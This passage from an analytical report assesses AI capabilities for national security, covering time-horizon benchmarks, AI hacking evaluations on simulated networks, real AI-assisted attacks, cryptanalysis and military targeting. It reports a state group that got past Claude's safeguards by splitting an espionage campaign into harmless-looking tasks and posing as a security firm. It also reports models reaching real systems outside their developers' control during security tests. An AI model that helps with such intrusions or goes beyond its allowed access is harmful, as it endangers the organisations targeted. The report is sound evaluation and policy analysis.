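| Self-driving | METR | 2025 comparison | about 20 months | 1.5 times |

### The sudden rise in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The annualised rate was at least 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

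Counterexamples do not explain the rise, although finding one exception to a general claim can be easier than proving that the claim always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The economics of the work help explain the speed. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, with full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. That success rate is high enough in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs and another attempt is cheap, but it would make a self-driving car useless.

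Another possible reason is that an ability can improve at a constant rate for years before outsiders see much of it. Suppose each problem in a set would take a skilled person 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work. On the time-horizon curve, with the slope used earlier, a model with a ten-hour horizon would solve 3% of them. If the horizon grew tenfold a year, the share would be 17% after one year and 60% after two. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how long a person would need for a problem that no person has solved.

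### Weaknesses in the measurements

The best models are now too capable for many of the tests to measure well. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. AISI's hacking suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Harder tests take a lot of skilled labour to create. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

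The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it changed its task suite in January 2026, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

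A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They expect that difficulty could also rise unevenly across tasks longer than the present ones, which forecasts that simply extend the trend line don't account for.

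Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits each attempt at its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study's findings, gives GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of 3.1 hours with the standard token budget and 10.5 hours after a second run at the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. That gain equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent growth rate, though some of it may come simply from having a second try. Even so, a state willing to spend heavily on one important target could have abilities today that a standard test would show only in next year's models.

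Agents do worse on real work than on tests, because real work is messier. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Agents also score lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the tasks its researchers delegate that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks.

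Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known curves are badly misleading. He uses data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's staff use coding agents. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the curves predict.

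One weakness of Naam's comparison is that he inferred the models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks rather than using horizons measured by METR. Another is that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower an agent's success rate without making it less able. His claim about growth matters more. If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor, useful abilities would arrive later but at the same pace, whereas a widening gap would mean that the published doubling times are too short for practical purposes. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether the gap is widening.

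The gap between test and real-world performance should also be smaller for proving theorems, which is much the same task in both settings, than for breaking into defended networks. AISI says its results do not show how hacking skills will translate to real systems with active defences.

Hardly any public measures exist for military and industrial abilities. Driving was the only physical activity in METR's comparison, and AISI's published trends deal mainly with hacking, software, chemistry and biology. Armed forces have good reason to keep their own test results secret. A time horizon might also be the wrong measure for these abilities. METR could not calculate a meaningful one for video understanding because the length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it. Finding a submarine in hours of sonar recordings may be similar, in which case the useful measures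 would be how many submarines the system finds and how many false alarms it raises.

### Together or separately

Dafoe's reason for sorting capabilities holds only if they arrive separately, but there is evidence that they arrive together. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into a single index of capability. AISI found rapid improvement in every domain it tested. It calculates that the length of the METR software tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months after late 2024, close to the 4.7 months it estimates for hacking tasks. One would expect similar rates if hacking skill were largely a by-product of general progress in programming and reasoning.

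The fact that capabilities improve together over time is weaker evidence of a link between them than it seems. A child's height and vocabulary also rise together, but nobody would use one to predict the other in an adult. The benchmarks are also a biased sample. METR acknowledges that they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also acknowledges that researchers may choose domains where they expect progress soon.

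The first argument that capabilities will arrive separately is the difference between 3 months and 20 months. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers in both. A fourth measure, on which models had no access to outside tools, showed no similar acceleration, though there was little early data for it. A computer can't automatically check whether a research question is a good one, and models still fell short on METR's judgement tasks in November.

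A model's abilities can be uneven even within one subject. In AISI's tests, models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. They could also retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the design. For example, they failed to join the sequences in the right order.

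Even if all abilities improved at the same rate, they would not arrive together, because some start far behind. In METR's comparison, the time horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for the leading cluster. If horizons double every four months, computer use would need 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years, to reach the level the leading cluster had already reached. That is several times as long as open-weight models have taken to catch up at hacking, so a rival could copy the first ability long before anyone had the second.

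Capabilities seem to arrive in clusters. Programming, mathematics and hacking share skills, have answers that a computer can check, and have improved rapidly in the same models. Progress has been slower in driving and in work that depends on judgement. A government that learns that a rival's model can prove hard theorems should assume that the model has also become better at hacking. It would learn much less about the rival's ability to find submarines, which also depends on sensors at sea and on recordings that navies do not publish.

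## Breaking into computers and breaking codes

Of the abilities that have improved fastest, hacking has the most obvious use against a rival, and intelligence agencies can adopt it quickly because they already hack. Codebreaking also aims to read or forge what a rival wants to protect, but it attacks the mathematics that secures a message instead of the computer that stores it.

### How an intrusion works

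Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider make the program do things its owner never intended. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, or flaw. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, and a patch is the developer's fix. A flaw that attackers use before the developer knows about it is called a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to fix it.

An intruder usually starts by finding which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, then looks for a way in. This may be an exploit, but it is often a stolen password or an employee deceived by an email. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder uses it to gain the rights of more powerful accounts and move through other machines to the secrets or controls they want. They must avoid being noticed throughout. A spy who wants to stay for years must also keep access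 when the owner updates the machines and changes the passwords.

Every stage used to need skilled people, who are scarce. An AI that handles one stage saves an expert some time. If it can link all the stages, an agency no longer needs a team for each target and can attack many more at once.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's simplest hacking tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests only one skill, whereas on a cyber range a model has to complete dozens of steps in sequence and recover when one fails.

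The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI later used to compare open-weight and closed models, simulates an attack on a company network from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit.

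Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Each version made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so chance could explain the difference in their results.

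AISI had deliberately left a weak route through The Last Ones, and the network had no defenders, so a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it for attackers. The models received one objective, to gain administrator control of the research zone, and no further guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

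AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on December 1. All three models came from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a network and breaking into one are different jobs, although some news stories compare those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of winning twelve runs in a row, so the true success rate on this range is probably higher than 78%.

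To break in, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The models' methods matter as much as how often they got in, because a model that only repeats known techniques becomes less useful as defenders learn to block them, while one that does original research can keep finding new ones.

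For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The result therefore overstates the risk a company faces from ordinary OpenAI customers. But a government that trains its own models or downloads open ones can remove the safeguards too, so this was the right way to test what a state could do.

A more serious limitation is that a configuration error in the network let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into its outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The result is therefore strong evidence that they can move through a network, but only weak evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

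Zero Energy also had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. A 15-hour run gives a good team plenty of time to do both. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. However, AISI did not try larger budgets or a human expert guiding the model, either of which might have improved the results.

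OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. AISI believes its results support the rating, mainly because of the second condition.

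### Tests on real software

A simulated network may contain mistakes that its builders never noticed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reduces this problem by using current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, and in an up-to-date mobile device. The browser flaw alone would not be enough to take over a normal computer, because an attacker would also have to break a protective layer that Irregular had switched off for the test.

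Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets. AISI had seen the same model defeat a network that it also called hardened, but the two organisations were probably describing different kinds of target. A company network combines many products, and an intruder can exploit the way they fit together even if each one is well made. The models AISI tested also had that unintended head start.

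Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, succeeding at 52% of evasion tasks compared with 51%, even though its average on long multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%. This is a serious weakness for spying, because an intelligence agency may want to read a ministry's email for years, while a criminal who wants to lock a hospital's files needs to stay hidden for only a few hours.

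### What attackers have done with AI

The first well-documented case of an AI doing most of the work in a spying operation came a year before Zero Energy. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described how a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

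Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. The figure of 80 to 90% measures the amount of work, not its importance, since people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. Even so, a team that has to make only a few decisions per target can pursue far more targets than one that has to type every command.

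In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their developers' control during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These accidents show that many real organisations are much easier targets than Zero Energy.

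Criminals also use AI to break into computers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June another attacker built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious software against different security products and looked for ways to escape detection. The second case is more worrying for governments because the attacker was working on the weakness that Irregular found.

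Attacks nevertheless grew much less than these abilities for most of 2026. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed in the autumn. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using frameworks (ready-made software that directs AI agents) that security testers had written for legitimate work. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to carry out an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals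 and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited. The agents worked faster and more cheaply than people, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failures, but they were easy to detect. The NCSC attributes much of their spread to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to closed ones. Open models are several months behind the best models, which helps explain why these intrusions look much cruder than the ones at AISI.

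The difference may also arise because defenders count only the attacks they notice. If a state quietly used a strong private model, its intrusions could be missing from every figure for months or years. The record is therefore better evidence about careless attackers than about the best ones.

### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

AI has already increased the number of software flaws people find. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted about 48,200 new entries in 2025 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, adds that another count was slightly lower and that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching.

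Attackers exploit only a small part of this total. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compares the number of flaws that VulnCheck first learned were being exploited in a given period with the number published in that period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. In November, VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4%.

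If attackers keep exploiting the same share of flaws, the number they exploit will grow as the total grows. If they eventually exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that will be 1,400, whereas VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Google's researchers use a different standard and count fewer exploited flaws, but they found a faster rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be two thirds higher than for 2025.

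Flaws found by AI do not seem more dangerous than others. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted searching, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that the impact of AI so far has been "real but modest". His conclusion covers only the first half of the year, before the Astra models and the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported. He also notes that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

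Attackers have also become quicker. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. About 23% of exploited flaws were first exploited on or before the day of publication, so even immediate patching would not have been enough. For the rest, installing patches within a week avoids most of the danger.

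Many organisations take far longer, and the developers who write the patches can also fall behind. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with Claude, announced more than 23,000 findings in its early months. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about one fix for every 23 flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). An AI can search thousands of programs at once, but a maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a correction and make sure it breaks nothing else.

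Publishing a patch creates a new danger for anyone who does not install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI for this, and think it may be easier for them than discovering zero-days. Organisations that install patches slowly therefore face more risk as developers publish them faster. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's annual review found that even hackers linked to states often exploit flaws that already have a patch.

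### Why more searching may help attackers first and defenders later

Both sides can use the same AI to look for flaws, so it is not obvious who gains. By lowering the cost of searching, AI has an effect similar to a large increase in investment by both sides. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some kinds of conflict, such an increase favours attackers at first and defenders later. In a land invasion, for example, more troops on both sides help the invader as long as the defender has too few to cover the whole border. Once the defender can cover all of it, further troops mostly help the defence.

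A small example shows how this applies to software. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, and so does the defender, independently. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker needs at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any single flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender does not is p × (1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is:

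**chance of a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20**

| Chance p that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 2% |

In this example, the attacker and defender are always equally good at searching for flaws, and only the total amount of searching changes. When both search badly, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search moderately well, the attacker almost always finds something the defender overlooked. When both search almost perfectly, the defender has already repaired nearly everything.

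Nobody knows the real value of p, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Google's researchers counted 5,045 published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Discoveries should be slowing down if defenders had found nearly all the flaws, so the increase suggests that software in general is still far from the safe end of the table, though some well-studied programs may be closer to it.

The number of flaws also matters. If there were 1,000 flaws instead of 20 and each side found 99% of them, the attacker would almost certainly have one that the defender had missed. Both sides would need to find 99.98% to bring the chance back to 18%. A thousand is a realistic number, since developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more flaws than that in a single month in the autumn of 2026.

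### Slow patches and new code

The example assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. To account for delay, let a be the probability that the attacker finds a given flaw, and d the probability that the defender has both found it and installed the patch in time. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20. If both sides find 99% of flaws but the defender installs only 90% of the patches before the attacker strikes, d falls to 0.89 and the attacker's chance rises from 18% to 90%. Better searching by the defender cannot make up for this, because the delay comes after the search.

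New code brings new flaws. Suppose a developer releases an update every month, each with 20 new flaws, and both sides again find 99% of them. The attacker then has an 18% chance each month of finding at least one flaw the developer missed, and a 91% chance over a year. The developer has the advantage of being able to search the code before releasing it. A company that refuses to publish an update until its AI stops finding flaws might push d much closer to 1, but it would release updates more slowly.

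Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently probably makes the defenders' prospects look worse than they are. If both sides use the same model in the same way, they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, a defender who searches first can fix every flaw the attacker would have found. This is the best argument for giving software makers a new model before anyone else. It also explains why a secret model is so valuable to an attacker. If a state's model finds flaws that no other model can, its exploits will keep working until other models catch up.

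Adding layers of defence can also greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success, but it makes almost no difference unless each layer is already fairly good. If an intruder needs a separate usable flaw in each of three layers, and the chance is 18% for each, the chance of getting through all three is only 0.6%. At the middle of the table, where the chance for each layer is 99.7%, the chance of getting through all three is still 99%.

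### Who can put AI to work sooner

Who wins depends on much more than the number of flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that hackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might alter each. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer, with AI strengthening some advantages on both sides and weakening others. He describes these judgements as preliminary.

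The argument that attackers need only one success is compatible with the argument that they must get through every defence, because an attacker can choose among many targets but has to pass through several layers of defence in the one it chooses. A criminal gang that will accept any victim benefits most from having many targets. A spy agency that wants the plans of one particular submarine has to get through the defences around them, so AI may help the gang more even if both have the same model.

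Defenders differ just as much. A large software company can pay for a skilled team around the clock and repair its own products, while a small water company depends on other people's software and may have nobody to install the patches. Lohn adds that the balance between attack and defence can refer to cost, damage, vulnerability to threats or the temptation to attack first, and that one can change without the others. He argues that knowing which way AI shifts the balance is more useful to a government deciding what to do than knowing who is ahead now.

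Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the most direct case that the shift favours attackers for now. He argued, as Martin reported in September, that attackers get clearer feedback than defenders. An exploit either works or fails, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders have no such clear signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder who has not yet acted. Clear feedback is also why AI improved so quickly at programming and mathematics.

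Mistakes also do more harm to the defender. An attacker whose exploit fails can try another, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote workers and a new firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Chismon wrote that some company directors would see little difference between such disruption and a successful attack. Somebody therefore has to approve each action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed.

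His reasoning is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which must protect running systems. It is weaker for companies that write software, because they can test a patch on copies before releasing it and check automatically whether the exploit still works. AI may therefore make new software much safer while organisations that use old software become less safe.

Six weeks after Chismon's article, the NCSC judged in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are compatible if they refer to different periods. Chismon described defensive agents that can't yet be trusted, while the NCSC described an advantage that defenders could gain with money and discipline. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument also implies that defenders gain the advantage later, but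 they don't say when.

Governments are already spending on cyber defence. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws in important infrastructure. An earlier pilot on government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. NATO's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, according to an official interviewed in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026).

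The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their hacking by 2028. It also thinks it highly likely that criminals will by then have used AI-powered malware to hold part of Britain's critical infrastructure to ransom. Whether a state could go further and disable a rival's defences in a single attack depends on how many intrusions it could keep hidden and ready at the same time.

### Key strength and the attack on HAWK

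Intelligence agencies often avoid codebreaking by stealing a message from the sender's or recipient's computer, where it is readable. Breaking the code itself is much harder but can yield more, because one discovery may expose the messages of everyone who uses that code.

Cryptographers use bits to measure how hard a code is to break. A strength of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key and about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

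Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. A digital signature proves that a message or software update comes from its stated source. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signatures now in use. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

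HAWK was not yet in use, so no deployed system was at risk. Standards bodies invite experts to attack candidates so that the weak ones fail early, and others have failed this way. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru attacked SIKE, another candidate for protection against quantum computers, and recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

The HAWK attack matters strategically because experts had studied the scheme for two years without finding it. A state that discovered such an attack would have a strong reason to keep it secret until its rivals had adopted the standard. It could then forge a supplier's signature and make malicious software look like a genuine update. The attack cost $100,000, a small sum for a state and even for many companies. However, one success does not show how many other schemes a model would fail to break for the same money,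 so this figure cannot be treated as the cost of breaking any code.

### RSA and the codes in use

RSA, which dates from the 1970s, still protects many websites, emails and software updates. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product into those primes can work out the private key. For decades researchers have competed to factor a published list of such numbers, and their records indicate which key lengths can be broken.

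In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, which is 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports two further records, RSA-260 (862 bits) and RSA-896 (896 bits).

The length of an RSA key is not the same as its strength, because there are much faster ways to factor a number than trying every possible key. For the best general method, the number field sieve, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to:

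**exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))**

By this formula, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as RSA-250. Six years of better hardware and software could account for that gain, so the records alone are not evidence that AI has found a fundamentally faster way to factor. A 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, which a wealthy state could probably afford for an important target. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

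| System | Current use | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | None, withdrawn as a candidate | Strength effectively halved |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards of 2024 designed to resist quantum computers | Spreading | No direct effect, as they rest on different mathematical problems from HAWK |
| RSA with 1,024 bits or fewer | Some old devices and software | The shortest keys are breakable, and 1,024 bits is close to the record |
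| RSA with 2,048 bits or more | Very common | Far out of reach of the method behind the records |
| AES, which scrambles the content of most encrypted messages and files | Almost universal | None, as it depends on neither problem |

The table would look very different if an AI found a method that broke the encryption formula itself. Developers can patch an ordinary flaw in days, but replacing a code used in billions of devices takes years. Even after the replacement, a state that had recorded a rival's messages in the old code could read them all, including those sent long before the discovery.

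## Military targeting and autonomous weapons

An intercepted message may reveal where an enemy has parked a missile launcher, but an army still has to hit the launcher before it drives away. Soldiers call the steps in such an attack the kill chain: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, guide a weapon to it and assess the result. AI now does part of the work at every step. Speeding up one step gains little if a slower one holds up the rest.

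### From sensor to strike

Detection was slow for decades because cameras recorded far more than people could watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer vision, AI trained on labelled images, can search all of these images and mark anything that looks like a vehicle or a launcher.

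An analyst identifying an object has to work out what it is, whose it is and whether it is still in use. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that puts video, radar and intercepted signals on one map removes much of the collecting, but it does not help if the underlying record is wrong.

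Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether international law permits a strike and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. AI can rank targets and propose the aircraft best placed to hit them. It is less useful for the policy question, because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, and nobody can score those effects quickly. Summers argues that militaries cannot maintain their present standard of human oversight at machine speed, and that allies should agree now which judgements to leave to people.

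A weapon steered by a person depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. An onboard camera and small computer can then take over the steering. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, AI can review damage reports after a strike and draw up a new target list within minutes. Mistakes at this step carry over into the next round of strikes. For example, if the software counts a burnt decoy as a destroyed launcher, the real launcher drops off the list.

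### Maven in exercises and in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines these steps on one screen. It uses computer vision to detect objects in live video and draws a yellow box around each one. A user selects a box, compares the aircraft or missile batteries within reach, orders the strike and watches the result. Large language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now use Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it has spread to logistics and budgeting.

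The best-known claim about Maven is that it cut targeting staff from more than 2,000 people to about 20. The figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In those exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's American targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US history. However, the corps was not under enemy fire, and Probasco's interviewees had helped to build or run the system. Tech Brew later applied the same numbers to the war in Iran, which began years after the exercises.

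Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour with Maven, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split these evenly and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be long enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but hardly long enough for a policy adviser to consider the decision.

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, used Maven on a much larger scale. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. The comparison with Iraq is safer because it uses a real campaign, but neither comparison separates Maven's contribution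 from that of extra aircraft and missiles.

In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed official from inside the programme makes larger claims, crediting computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. The book also gives a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. If the book's figure is right, finding targets was no longer the slowest step there, and the limit was something else, perhaps aircraft, munitions, human review or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

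Computing power may become another limit. Maven used about 20 billion tokens on one day of the war, according to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said he worried less about the adversary than about whether his department could keep up with demand.

A high target count can also reflect a lower standard for selecting targets. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. That is more than 700 times the earlier rate, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the targets were justified.

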